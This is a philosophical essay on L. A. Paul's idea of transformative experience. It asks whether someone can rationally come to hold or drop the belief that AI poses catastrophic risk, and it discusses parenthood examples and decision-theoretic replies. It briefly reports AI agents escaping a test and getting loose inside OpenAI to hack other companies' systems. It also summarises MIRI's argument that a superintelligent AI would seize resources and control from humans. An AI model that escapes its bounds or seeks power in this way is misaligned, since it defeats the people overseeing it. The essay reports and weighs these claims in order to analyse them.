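# Transformative Experience and the Rationality of Adopting a New Worldview

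## Worldviews, beliefs and the question about AI risk

The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches a person something she could not have learned without it and also changes what she cares about or who she takes herself to be. Her standard example is becoming a parent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* lists many other candidates, including war, falling in love, gaining or losing a sense, and changes of ideology such as religious conversion. Paul argues that nobody can assess the choice to undergo such an experience in advance in the usual way. A large change of belief may also raise this difficulty, at least where the belief shapes how a person judges many other things. Coming to expect a catastrophe from artificial intelligence, or ceasing to expect one, is a possible case.

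Suppose that Ruth runs malaria programmes for a charity. A friend who works on AI safety, the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems under control, keeps urging her to "take AI risk seriously". Ruth is willing to read a few essays, but she hesitates because the friend now sees every product launch as a step towards disaster and regards malaria as a secondary problem. She suspects that she too would come to judge her work, her savings and her colleagues differently, rather than just adding one belief, and that by then the new judgements would look right to her.

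Owen has the opposite problem. He left a bank to work on AI safety, and he sleeps badly. His sister urges him to drop the whole thing, and he can imagine that after a year away, the papers that alarm him now would look like hype and his fear like a phase. Ruth and Owen both expect to approve of the change once they have made it, but neither is sure how much weight to give that approval.

### Beliefs, standards and decisions

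Ruth and Owen each stand to lose a worldview, a connected set of beliefs, values and habits of judgement through which a person interprets much else. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, give a similar account with more parts: assumptions, vocabulary, interpretations of evidence, epistemic tools, predictions and possibly values. They think these parts support each other. A worldview is therefore much broader than an opinion. Someone who learns that she had the population of Peru wrong can correct the figure without changing much else that she believes.

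Some standard vocabulary makes the difference easier to state. A credence is a degree of confidence in a claim, between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true). Epistemic standards are the rules, habits and starting credences by which a person decides what counts as evidence and how strongly it supports a claim. Conditionalisation is the rule, named in honour of nobody but usually associated with Thomas Bayes, for revising credences when evidence comes in: the new credence in a hypothesis H should equal the old credence in H given the evidence E. In symbols,

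P_new(H) = P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E).

Suppose Ruth's credence in H, the claim that people will permanently lose control of advanced AI, is 0.1. She reads that AI agents have escaped from a test and attacked another company's computers. She thinks such a report has a probability of 0.6 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. Her overall probability for the report was 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.33, so her new credence in H is 0.06 / 0.33, or about 0.18.

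Two of her colleagues also start at 0.1 and read the same report. One thinks that testers who look for escapes will find some whether or not H is true, so he gives the report a probability of 0.5 either way, and his credence stays at 0.1. The other thinks that such a report would be very surprising if AI stays under control. She gives it a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.1 if H is false, and her credence rises to 0.5. All three have conditionalised correctly. They disagree because their epistemic standards differ, and the formula has no step for changing those standards. If Ruth came to weigh such reports as her second colleague does, that change would need some other justification.

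Decisions also depend on values. In the standard theory, a person gives each possible outcome a utility, a number for how good it is to her. The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by her credence that it will happen, and the rational choice is the option with the highest expected utility. Suppose Ruth is deciding whether to put money into her pension. Saving the money has a utility of 10 if she lives to spend it and 0 if she does not, while spending it now has a utility of 4. If her credence that she will live to retire is 0.9, saving has an expected utility of 9, so she should save. If her credence falls to 0.3, saving has an expected utility of only 3, so she should spend the money now. This calculation depends on the assumption, which Paul attacks, that she knows her utilities and that they will not change.

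### What a person can choose

People cannot believe something just by deciding to. If a man were offered a thousand pounds to believe by noon that Lisbon is the capital of Spain, he might say that it is, but he would not believe it. Philosophers say that people lack direct control over their beliefs. This seems to mean that Ruth has no choice to make about AI risk, since the evidence either convinces her or does not.

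However, she can influence her beliefs indirectly by choosing what to read, whom to talk to and where to work. Nielsen (2023) describes doing this deliberately. He set aside a few weeks to work out what he thought about the existential risk from artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, but it took several months of reading, thinking and talking. He wrote up the outcome as an imaginary interview because a conventional essay would have implied more confidence than he thought anyone was entitled to. Nielsen chose to investigate the question without choosing what he would conclude, and he badly misjudged how long it would take. Indirect control over beliefs is probably typically this imprecise.

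"Choosing a worldview" makes sense if it means choosing actions that one can expect to change one's worldview. For example, Ruth could take a job at her friend's organisation, and Owen could go back to the bank and stop reading the forums. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, told a conference of machine-learning researchers that each of them has to decide which camp they are in, or where they stand between the camps. People can't obey this as an instruction to believe something, but they can act on the options he went on to describe: to build wealth quickly, before AI makes their skills worthless, or to build skills that AI will amplify. He warned that those who choose wealth and turn out to be wrong will have wasted perhaps the best time in history for acquiring such skills.

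Indirect control seems philosophically untroubling when it only involves gathering evidence. Nielsen's months of reading seem to have been like this, so far as they gave him facts and arguments to weigh by standards he already had. A new job and new friends might do more. They can change which facts a person notices, whose word she trusts and what she hopes for, so that the change extends beyond her beliefs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Saul's conversion on the road to Damascus, which changed his whole way of living along with his opinions.

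### Two outlooks on AI

People who hold the AI risk worldview think advanced AI may well cause human extinction or a permanent loss of control, and they judge much else in that light. Its starkest statement is the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. The book's central claim, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. MIRI's *The Problem* argues for the same conclusion in five steps. First, AI progress will not stop at the human level, because machines are faster than brains and easier to copy and improve. Second, a superintelligent system will pursue goals persistently, because succeeding at long and difficult tasks requires it. Third, its goals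 will very likely be the wrong ones, because developers train these systems rather than design them piece by piece, and training tends to produce stand-ins for the intended goal, much as evolution gave humans a taste for sugar and fat rather than for healthy eating. Fourth, almost any wrong goal is lethal, because resources and control help with nearly every goal and humans are in the way. Fifth, governments can still prevent the disaster by halting progress towards superintelligence, and they should start by building the means to shut down frontier projects. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of extinction above 90% if there is no aggressive policy response. People can share the worldview with much lower estimates. MIRI quotes Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most cited scientists in the field, giving 10% within twenty years on one occasion and more than 50% on another.

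The normal-technology worldview is the outlook on which AI is a powerful but ordinary technology that spreads gradually and that societies can govern by familiar means. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor named it in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. They separate inventing AI methods from building products, deciding to use them, and slowly reorganising firms, habits and laws around them, and they argue that each stage has a speed limit. Their model is electric power, whose benefits took nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station to appear in productivity figures, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and working methods. They expect AI to take decades too, even if its abilities improve quickly.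 They consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent, and they think that people and organisations can keep control of AI without any scientific breakthrough. They do worry about accidents, misuse and inequality, and their remedy is resilience, the capacity of institutions to absorb shocks and adapt. They argue that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters worse if AI turns out to be normal. They present this view as the median outcome and attach no probabilities to it.

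Each outlook includes a view about what counts as evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor noticed a surge of interest in their essay after OpenAI released GPT-5, which many people found disappointing, and they told these new sympathisers that they had misunderstood. Their forecast rests on slow adoption, so a weak model does not support it and a technical breakthrough would not undermine it. This kind of news leaves them unmoved, like Ruth's colleague. Rising capability is, by contrast, close to the centre of MIRI's view.

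The gap appears again in an exchange with Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a scenario in which runaway AI progress begins soon. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting events such as elections. Alexander replied that there was no reason to expect evolution to have brought human brains to the maximum possible forecasting skill. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that by human ability they had always meant what people can do with their tools, including AI. They concluded that the two sides were talking past each other, and declined to write a point-by-point rebuttal because it would only continue this.

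By late 2026 the two camps were emphasizing different events from that year. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer*, devoted much of their review to the AI agents that got loose inside OpenAI and then hacked other companies. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, stressed a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose results are easy to check, which had improved rapidly, and its performance on open-ended research, where expert reviewers had rejected leading AI agents' papers. Both observations can be true, and neither settles the dispute.

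Both worldviews are open to revision, though. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves, and Narayanan now defends the framework only "unless and until" such a discontinuity arrives. A worldview also may not have to change all at once. The two men warn that mixing their outlook with that of *AI 2027* risks incoherence, but they also say that their economic and safety arguments hardly overlap, and that a reader can consistently accept one set without the other. Someone who expects slow economic change but doubts that people can keep control of very capable systems would then hold a coherent position between the two camps. How much Ruth has to fear from one new belief depends on how closely it is connected to the others.

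### What "taking AI risk seriously" can mean

When Ruth's friend asks her to take AI risk seriously, he may only be asking her to give the arguments a hearing. Nielsen did that, and so do some of the best-known opponents of the AI risk worldview. Kapoor and colleagues say they take self-improving AI seriously and plan to test for it regularly. Narayanan says the same and adds that he is not very worried about it. Reading and testing are actions, so Ruth can choose whether to do them, and the central question is whether she can have good reason to refuse. Avoiding an argument for fear of being persuaded ordinarily looks like a vice, but less so if she expects the argument to persuade her through something other than its merits.

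The friend may instead want Ruth to assign the danger a credence too large to ignore. Hinton's 10% would be large enough, and even 1% might be, given the stakes. Ruth cannot adopt a credence just because someone urges her to. She has to ask which credence the evidence supports, and by whose standards, since her two colleagues read the same report and arrived at 0.1 and 0.5.

Or he may want her to organise her life and judgement around the risk, as Soares has. Gioino (2026), in *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*, reports that Soares has stopped saving for retirement and thinks humanity more likely than not has less than ten years left. At odds like those, Ruth's own pension calculation would come out close to even or against saving. But a high credence does not by itself require such a life. Owen could still think the danger is grave and return to the bank,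 because he doubts that his work makes a difference or because he wants to sleep. And Ruth could change careers at a credence of 0.05 if she thought she could do more good working on AI risk than on malaria.

People easily confuse these meanings. The friend may think he is asking Ruth for an afternoon's reading, while she thinks he is asking for the rest of her working life, and she may refuse the reading because she dreads the larger commitment. Owen's sister could cause the same confusion by telling him to "drop it", which might mean that he should read less, worry less or change his job. When a whole way of living is at issue, the central question is whether Ruth or Owen can rationally choose or refuse it, given that the choice would change the values and standards they would use to decide.

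## Paul's argument that transformative choices cannot be assessed in advance

Ruth could work out what to do about her pension because she knew roughly how much the money would be worth to her in old age. Paul argues that in some of the most important choices people make, they can't estimate how much the outcome would be worth to them without going through with the choice.

In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of *Transformative Experience* (2014), Paul imagines a person who gets a single chance to become a vampire. She would gain immortality, great strength and new senses, but she would have to avoid sunlight and live on the blood of cows and chickens. All her friends have already accepted. They say they would never go back and can't explain why to a mere human. Paul thinks this person cannot choose rationally by comparing the two lives, because she cannot know what a vampire's life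 is like. Her friends' enthusiasm is doubtful evidence, since they now have the preferences of vampires and may love a life that she, as she is now, would hate.

Nobody faces this choice, but Paul uses it to illustrate a structure she finds in real choices, above all the decision to have a first child.

### The steps of the argument

Paul (2015), in *What You Can't Expect When You're Expecting*, describes a couple who are able to have a child and wonder whether they want one. They picture life with a child and life without one, and they choose whichever looks better. Guides for prospective parents recommend roughly this. Paul's argument that it cannot produce a rational choice, which newspapers and blogs were already debating in 2013, runs as follows:

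1. To choose rationally, a person needs at least an approximate value for each outcome she is comparing.
2. When she decides by picturing her future, those values depend mostly on what living each outcome will be like for her. Paul's term for this kind of value is subjective value.
3. Nobody can know what certain outcomes are like without living them, so the person cannot give them even an approximate value beforehand.
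4. Living through such an outcome may also replace her core preferences, and then the values themselves will have changed.

Paul begins with ordinary decision theory but relaxes its standard. She does not require exact numbers, and she allows that people can choose rationally while being ignorant or mistaken about a good deal. But she does not count made-up values. She compares the prospective parent to someone who enters a lottery without knowing the prize.

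The second step is a claim about how people decide nowadays. Paul grants that people once had children because they needed an heir or more hands on the farm, and her argument does not apply to choices made for such reasons. Krishnamurthy (2013), in *A last thought on Paul: why phenomenal values*, thought this made the conclusion much less alarming than it first sounds, since it rules out only one kind of reason for having a child. Bykvist and Stefánsson (2017), in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, also treat Paul's claim as relative to what she sees as a cultural paradigm of rational choice. They are right about the scope, and Paul says much the same herself. But the conclusion still matters, because most people who agonise over having children want to know what it would be like, and few would be content to decide without considering it.

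For the third step, Paul relies on Mary, a character invented by the philosopher Frank Jackson. Mary is a brilliant neuroscientist who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She knows all the scientific facts about light, the eye and the brain, but when she walks out and sees something red, she still learns what it is like to see red. Jackson was attacking physicalism, roughly the view that the physical facts are all the facts. Paul leaves that dispute aside and takes only the point that Mary could not have got this knowledge from books. Paul calls seeing red epistemically transformative for Mary. Paul adds that Mary cannot tell beforehand whether seeing red will thrill or terrify her, or how strongly. Even if she somehow knew that she would feel joy, she would not know what joy at seeing red is like.

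Mary's case supports less than Paul takes from it. Mary very plausibly can't know what red looks like before she sees it, but she might still be able to know that she will enjoy it. In Jackson's version, she has a complete science of the brain, from which she might be able to work out what feelings the sight of red will cause. Paul has to assume that Mary lacks this knowledge for the value to stay unknown. Paul justifies this on the fair ground that no real person has such knowledge, but that makes the unknown value a gap in what people currently know about themselves, and much of the criticism of Paul focuses on this gap.

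The vampire case better supports the fourth step. Someone who tastes Vegemite, the Australian yeast spread, for the first time learns something new but is otherwise unchanged. Becoming a vampire would also change what she wants, which Paul calls personal transformation. This change creates a separate difficulty. Suppose a woman who loves her quiet weekends would rate life with a baby at −5 now, but at +8 after having the baby. Even if an oracle told her both numbers, she would still have to decide which to use.

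Paul uses parenthood to show that some real experiences are both epistemically and personally transformative. New parents see and touch their newborn, go through exhaustion and hormonal change, and often care about different things afterwards. Fathers commonly say the change began when they first saw or held the child. The change is not always happy, and Paul mentions postnatal depression. She concedes that parenthood does not transform everyone personally, but she thinks a first child is an epistemically new experience in any normal case. Her argument relies on this example more than any other, and critics attack it the most, because parenthood, unlike Mary's first sight of red, resembles many things people have already done.

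The argument also applies to people who decide against having children, since they rely on the same comparison. New Hampshire Public Radio (2013) quoted a blog post in which Paul and the sociologist Kieran Healy told people happy with either choice not to congratulate themselves on a wise decision, but to be thankful for their "good luck".

### The missing entry

Paul discusses two meal choices that show what is unusual about the problem. In the first, a diner at an unfamiliar restaurant in the American Midwest can order a plain steak or an oddly flavoured seafood dish. In the second, from Paul's talk *The Transformative Experience*, a traveller at breakfast in Thailand can order pineapple, which she likes, or durian, a fruit she has never tasted. Some people find durian repulsive, and others call it the king of fruits. The values below are invented.

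| Order | Outcome | Value | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steak | A decent steak | 5 | 1 |
| Seafood | A delicious dish | 9 | unknown |
| Seafood | A chewy, fishy dish | 1 | unknown |
| Pineapple | The taste of pineapple | 6 | 1 |
| Durian | The taste of durian | **unknown** | 1 |

The diner does not know how good the kitchen is. If p is the probability that the seafood turns out well, its expected value is 9p + 1(1 − p), or 1 + 8p, which beats the steak's 5 when p is above one half. She can ask the waiter how many people send the dish back. If she learns nothing, she can still use a rule that doesn't require probabilities. Under "maximin", a cautious rule, she would choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, which is the steak. Under "maximax", she would choose the option with the best possible outcome, which is the seafood. She can apply either rule because she has eaten good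 and bad seafood before and knows how much she minds the difference.

The traveller is certain that she will taste durian if she orders it, but she does not know what value to assign to that outcome, and every one of these rules needs that value as an input. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman suggested to Paul that one could split the outcome in two, "tastes delicious" and "tastes disgusting", so that the durian would be represented in the same way as the seafood. Paul answered that these descriptions do not help until the traveller knows how intense the delight or disgust would be, and that she needs the experience to know this. This seems too strong for a choice of breakfast, because someone who has eaten thousands of things has some idea of how good or bad a mouthful can get. Several decision theorists have replied to Paul by treating the value itself as uncertain. Paul's answer is more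 convincing for parenthood, where she thinks nobody can rationally narrow the range of possible values.

A prospective parent can decide using only what she does know, such as the cost and the lost sleep, if the unknown part is too small to change the answer. Suppose the known effects of having a child add up to −20. If the unknown part lies somewhere between −10 and +10, she should stay childless. If it could be anything from −100 to +100, the −20 is very little help to her. Paul thinks that parenthood is like the second case, and says that the value of the experience may "swamp" the rest. Known effects can also swamp unknown ones. If the Australian tourist board paid foreigners a large sum to try Vegemite, they could rationally accept without any idea of the taste.

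### Choosing from one's own point of view

Paul considers at length whether a prospective parent could look at how parenthood turns out for other people instead of trying to imagine her own future. Suppose researchers sorted everyone into lucky and unlucky parents and lucky and unlucky childless people, according to whether their choice left them better or worse off than the alternative would have. A person could then choose whatever gave her the best odds of ending up lucky. The studies Paul cites are mixed, but many find that parents with children at home are on average less satisfied with their lives. If Sally took these findings at face value, she should remain childless, even though she has always thought that a child would make her happy. If parents were more satisfied on average, Anne should have a baby despite always expecting to be miserable as a mother.

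Paul finds both decisions bizarre because Sally and Anne would have to treat their own view of their own future as irrelevant. She does not deny that people can learn from statistics and testimony, or that they could choose this way. On her account, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, a person chooses authentically when she assigns a value to the outcome herself instead of borrowing one from others. Paul therefore concludes, as Friedman puts it, that ignorance of the outcome makes it hard or impossible to choose both rationally and authentically, though Sally can do one or the other. Paul's own solution is to choose for the sake of discovering who one will become.

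The authenticity requirement rests largely on the feeling that Sally's and Anne's decisions are strange, so it matters whether other people share that feeling. Oktar and Lombrozo (2022), in *Deciding to be authentic*, ran five experiments that bear on this indirectly. In the first, 654 American adults each read about a choice in one of twelve areas, from playlists to medical treatment. In the romance version, the reader intuitively prefers Alex, but a scored list she made with a relationship counsellor favours Taylor, 65% to 35%. Because she has already deliberated, participants could not prefer intuition just to save effort. They thought people should rely on intuition much more in some areas, such as romance, than in others, such as investment. They also reported relying on it more than they thought they should.

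In the second experiment, 555 people judged a character who had followed either her gut or her list. They generally rated the gut choice as more authentic and as a better reflection of her true self. The difference was large for romance and playlists and small for investment and medicine, and across the twelve areas it closely tracked how much the first group had recommended intuition. The third experiment, with 631 people, matched the evidence behind the two methods, and the link between authenticity and intuition remained. Still, participants seem to want both intuition and deliberation in romance, and mostly deliberation in investment. For romance, they rated intuition at 4.83 out of 7 as a proper basis for choice and deliberation at 4.45. For investment, the ratings were 3.04 and 5.96.

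The last two experiments tested cause and effect. Oktar and Lombrozo told 177 people about a man called Alex who faced an important decision. They described it as either extremely important or not at all important to Alex that the decision reflect his true self. When this mattered to Alex, participants' support for using intuition was 1.36 points higher on the seven-point scale, and their support for deliberation did not differ significantly. Their support for following an expert's recommendation was 1.5 points lower, and for following an AI's, 1.7 points lower. The final experiment, with 526 people, specified whether the decision was about romance, a donation or an investment. The effect on intuition appeared again but was much weaker, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings instead of 15%.

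The results on advice are the most relevant to Paul, because they suggest that many people become reluctant to hand over a decision when they think it should express who someone is. However, all the choices were hypothetical, and none of the twelve areas was parenthood or any of Paul's other examples of transformative experiences. The participants also meant something different by authenticity. They linked it to gut feeling, while Paul's couple deliberate carefully but only from their own point of view. If Paul is right, a gut feeling about having children is no better informed than a list, because neither is based on experience. A widespread dislike of choosing by statistics also does not show that people would be wrong to do it.

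### Whether the experience can be known beforehand

Many philosophers reject the third step, at least for parenthood. Harman (2015), in *Transformative Experiences and Reliance on Moral Testimony*, argues that people can imagine pregnancy and parenthood beforehand, and that even if they couldn't, they could rely on what parents tell them. Someone who has brought up a much younger brother, or has watched a close friend become a mother, has at least some evidence about what parenthood is like. Krishnamurthy, in *We Can Make Rational Decisions to Have a Child*, also thinks that people can find the values they need. In a blog post, *More on phenomenal knowledge and rationality*, she argues that experiences of loving and caring for other people give a prospective parent an approximate idea, which she says is all the standard theory requires.

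Paul agrees that an approximation would be enough, so the dispute is only about whether anyone can get one. She says that looking after other people's children is different in kind from having one's own. A babysitter learns how to hold a bottle, but she doesn't carry the baby or give birth to it, and her hormones don't respond as a mother's do. These differences are real, but it is not clear how much they prove. Paul believes that a version of her argument applies to adoption, where the parents go through neither pregnancy nor birth, so the argument cannot depend on biology. An experience can also differ from similar experiences in many ways and still be about as good or bad as they would lead one to expect.

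The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a model by Zimmerman and Ullman of how people make such estimates. People sort experiences into a kind of family tree and judge a new one by its nearest relatives. Someone who has never eaten a yellow grape can start from red and green ones. If she rates green grapes at 6 and red ones at 7, she might expect 6 or 7 from a yellow one and would be surprised by a 1. If she has never eaten any grape, she should still have an expectation based on other fruit, but a vaguer one, because those relatives are more distant. The model is sensible for grapes, but it is much less obvious what the nearest relatives of parenthood are. Someone who starts from "demanding jobs" will expect something quite different from someone who starts from "falling in love".

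Others attribute the ignorance to poor imagination. Kind thinks that imagining a transformative experience differs only in degree from imagining an ordinary one. Someone who has never babysat can probably imagine doing it, and with enough skill, and perhaps the help of novels and films, she can build up from there to imagining being a parent. Arpaly calls people's imaginations "crappy". Most people, she points out, have never noticed that if a giraffe drank coffee, the coffee would be cold by the time it reached the stomach. They could in principle have worked this out, but had not thought of it. She adds that people overrate what they can imagine, as when a family refuses to believe a depressed relative's account of how he feels.

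If Arpaly is right, Paul has misdiagnosed the problem, but a prospective parent still has a poor picture of her future and probably trusts it too much. The difference from Paul's account is that she could improve the picture by asking about details and believing people who know more. Both accounts are weakest when the experience involves a new sense. Paul discusses a man, deaf from birth, who has built much of his life around the Deaf community and is considering a cochlear implant. It is hard to see what he could draw on to imagine hearing.

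Sharadin (2015), in *How You Can Reasonably Form Expectations When You're Expecting*, objects more directly, because he grants most of what Paul says. He argues that if nobody can know in advance what having a child is like, and this unknown part outweighs everything else, then a prospective parent only needs to know whether it will be good or bad, not how good or bad. She can often predict that, because what an experience is like for someone depends on plain facts about the experience and the person. For example, Vegemite is very salty, and "supertasters", who have unusually many and sensitive taste buds, tend to dislike strong flavours. So a supertaster can predict that she won't enjoy Vegemite, even though she can't imagine the taste. Sharadin thinks that similar generalisations hold for parenthood and for how experiences change people. A selfish man who adopts a puppy, for instance, may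 become a little less selfish, but he won't become completely selfless.

Paul concedes that a person could know the value of an experience without knowing what it is like. She imagines a perfect duplicate of you who has a child and reports back. The duplicate probably could not convey what it was like, but could tell you what values to assign, and you could then apply decision theory as usual. Paul doubts that real people have an adequate substitute for the duplicate. She thinks research on which psychological traits make for happy parents is at an early stage, and that people who feel sure they have the right traits are rationalising. Moss gives a further reason for doubt. If half of all mothers call childbirth miraculous, a woman who plans to refuse an epidural can't assume that her own chance is 50%, because the figure might be 10% among women who refuse one.

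Generalisations about who enjoys parenthood are probably weak evidence about whether it will be good for a particular person, but they are still evidence. Paul claimed that prospective parents cannot determine the value of parenthood "with any degree of accuracy at all". It is more plausible that they can estimate it, but poorly. In a symposium on her book, Paul (2019) also answers that telling a woman she will be happier as a mother does not give her knowledge of what being a mother will be like. That is true, but the woman could still use what she had learned to choose rationally. Her choice would fall short only of authenticity, so Paul's argument here depends heavily on requiring that choices be authentic.

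### Who faces a transformative choice

Paul replied to Harman in *Transformative choice: discussion and replies* (2015). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, she answered that someone with similar enough experience may know what parenthood is like, but that this person was transformed earlier, perhaps while bringing up her brother. Having a child of her own would not be transformative for her, so the same experience can be transformative for one person and not for another.

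This protects the thesis from counterexamples by definition, because anyone who turns out to have known what an experience was like no longer counts as someone for whom it was transformative. It leaves open how many people and choices the thesis still covers. The reply also fits poorly with Paul's original paper, which says that nieces, nephews and much younger siblings do not teach a person what having her own child will be like. In *My thoughts on L. A. Paul's "Transformative Experience"* (2025), the statistician Andrew Gelman notes that every decision to have a second or third child is directly informed by the first. He had already complained to Paul, in an exchange published as *Transformative experiences* (2015), that if she set aside these parents and everyone with long experience of childcare, she would be discussing only a subset of cases. Sharadin similarly thinks the argument can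 apply at most where an experience is very likely to change the person and she has no way to form reasonable expectations about how.

How small the subset is depends on how much knowledge counts as enough, and Kind's idea that this is a matter of degree seems more helpful than a yes-or-no definition. It is easy to estimate what eating a yellow grape will be like, and fairly easy to estimate what having a second child will be like. A first child is harder, particularly for an only child who has never held a baby, and hearing for the first time is harder still. The estimates get worse from one case to the next, with no obvious point at which a reasonable one becomes impossible. Paul's claim may be strictly true of the deaf man, and close enough to true of the only child to be a concern.

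These objections do little to weaken the fourth step. A woman who brought up her brother may know exactly what nights with a baby are like. Using generalisations like Sharadin's, she may also correctly predict that after a year as a mother she will care less about her career, which now matters a great deal to her, and won't miss it. Knowing this does not settle whether she should decide by her current preferences or her future ones.

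## Replies from decision theory, and choosing in order to find out

Decision theorists have mostly answered Paul's two problems, the unknown value of the experience and the change in values, with tools they already had. They treat the unknown value like any other uncertainty, by assigning probabilities to the possibilities. Some treat the change in values as a disagreement within a group made up of the same person at different times.

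### Treating unknown values as uncertain values

Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, argues that people who are unsure of their future likes and dislikes can still make decisions by estimating probabilities, just as they estimate the chance of rain when deciding whether to take an umbrella. Paul's traveller could attach no value to the taste of durian, so Pettigrew would divide it into several outcomes, each with a stated value: she tastes durian and values it at 9, she tastes it and values it at 1, and so on. She then knows the value of each outcome and only has to estimate how likely it is. The numbers include the intensity that Paul found missing from Harman's labels, "delicious" and "disgusting".

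Suppose Ines is deciding whether to emigrate. Staying is worth 5 to her. She thinks there is a 0.6 chance that she would value life abroad at 9 and a 0.4 chance that she would value it at −2. The expected value of going is 0.6 × 9 + 0.4 × (−2) = 4.6, so she should stay. If p is the chance that she would value life abroad at 9, emigrating is worth 11p − 2, which exceeds 5 when p is above 7/11, or about 0.64. Ines should spend an evening with people who have made the same move, since a small rise in p would change the answer.

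Pettigrew imagines a similar case about adoption, in which 10% of parents value being a parent at 10, 60% at 3 and 30% at −12. If someone treats these percentages as her own chances, the expected value of adopting is 1 + 1.8 − 3.6 = −0.8. If she values a childless life at 0, she should not adopt, even though 70% of these parents value parenthood positively.

Sometimes a person needs much less information than this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a mystery box invented by Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa. Everyone who looks into it has a good experience that nobody can describe, so a newcomer has a reason to look even though she has no idea what she will see. McKinnon's argument about gender transition starts instead from the person's present life. Many trans people suffer from severe depression before they transition, and if someone's present life is bad enough, she can rationally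 choose a new one without knowing what it will be like.

Paul answers that a choice made with other people's numbers isn't authentic. Pettigrew replies that he would consult other parents because their experience is evidence about what he would value. He contrasts this with someone who copies the majority's moral opinions because he lacks the courage to follow his own. The distinction seems right, and *Rational preference in transformative experiences* (2021) goes further, arguing that Paul's own definition of authenticity undermines her argument.

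Moss objects that people should act only on credences that amount to knowledge, and that raw statistics, like those in her epidural example, rarely provide it. Pettigrew agrees that credences copied straight from sparse statistics are a bad basis for action, but he thinks this is because they lack justification. In his view, people can use such statistics in other ways to form credences that are justified even when they fall short of knowledge.

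His defence gives Ines little guidance, though. If her evidence would justify any value of p between 0.4 and 0.8, then emigrating could be worth anything from 2.4 to 6.8. On Pettigrew's account she may adopt any credence in that range and act on it, so she can rationally go or stay. On this view, Paul was wrong to say that Ines cannot choose rationally.

Bykvist and Stefánsson, in *Epistemic Transformation and Rational Choice*, also deny that unfamiliar experiences pose a general problem for rational choice, but they think Paul's problem does arise for one type of agent. Ines could name some values that life abroad might have for her and say roughly how likely each was. An agent with Paul's problem could presumably do neither, because she cares only about what an experience is like and can form no opinion of how good it might be until she has had it. Few prospective parents are in this position,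 though the deaf man who wonders about hearing may be closer to it.

### Weighing present and future selves

Probabilities don't help with the change in values. Ines may be certain that she would come to love life abroad and still object now to becoming someone who loves it. Pettigrew came to this problem through his own decision about whether to adopt a child, which he had struggled with for more than ten years. He had watched friends become parents and begin to value time with their child above time with their friends.

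Pettigrew rejects the idea that people should give their later selves whatever those selves will want, because this gives too little weight to what they value now. He also rejects the claim that one set of values is correct for everyone, which he finds implausibly strong. He instead treats a person as something like a university. The University of Bristol is a single institution, though its members in 1925 were not its members in 2018. Ines is likewise one person with many successive selves, and her present self is a sort of chief executive who decides for them all until the next one takes over. To value an outcome, she should take a weighted average of the values that her past, present and future selves place on it. Pettigrew prefers an average because, if she combined those values in any other way, some weighted average would be closer to what every self values than her result.

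With only two selves, the sum is short. Suppose that Ines now values life abroad at 2, that after moving she would value it at 9, and that the old life is worth 6 to both selves. Call the future self's weight w, so that the present self's weight is 1 − w. Emigrating is then worth

2(1 − w) + 9w = 2 + 7w,

which is more than 6 only if w is greater than 4/7. If the two selves count equally, emigrating is worth 5.5 and Ines should stay. She might also be unsure that she would change. If the chance is 0.8, and she would otherwise go on valuing life abroad at 2, the future self's expected value falls to 7.6 and the threshold rises to 5/7.

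Pettigrew uses only the present self's credences for these probabilities. The decision therefore takes account of the future self's values but not her beliefs about what is true. This is harmless for Ines, whose question is mostly about how to live. It matters more for Ruth, whose future self would disagree with her about the facts.

Pettigrew's method also exposes a common mistake, which is to talk oneself into something on the grounds that one will be glad to have done it. Suppose that a man who joins the army would come to value army life at 7 and civilian life at 3. He would be glad he had joined. But if he had stayed a civilian, he would have valued civilian life at 8, so the relevant comparison is between 7 and 8. People can make the same mistake with regret. Pettigrew's Cheragh wants to write a novel, but knows that the work would raise her literary standards until her own book no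 longer met them. She would regret writing it, and she would also regret not writing it. Pettigrew thinks that neither regret should enter her calculation. If he is right, the approval that Ruth and Owen both expect to feel afterwards is not, by itself, a reason for either of them to change.

### What could fix the weight

Ines's decision now depends on w, and Pettigrew finds very few rules for setting its value. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), a post on the blog Open for Debate, he argues that the present self has something like a moral duty to give weight to future selves, who have to live with the decision. It may also owe something to past selves if they made sacrifices for it. He admits that this leaves "a lot of wiggle room". In the book, he adapts an idea from the philosopher Derek Parfit and suggests giving more weight to selves that share more with the present one, such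 as memories, beliefs and values.

This suggestion makes the method conservative about the largest changes. The more of Ines's outlook the move would replace, the less weight her future self gets, even if that self would be very happy. Parfit described an extreme case, in which a young Russian socialist expects to inherit a fortune and may lose his ideals when he does. He tells his wife to think of him as having ceased to exist if that happens. In effect, he gives the rich landowner he may become a weight of zero. Many people would sympathise with him, but probably fewer would sympathise with a bigot who took the same precaution against becoming tolerant.

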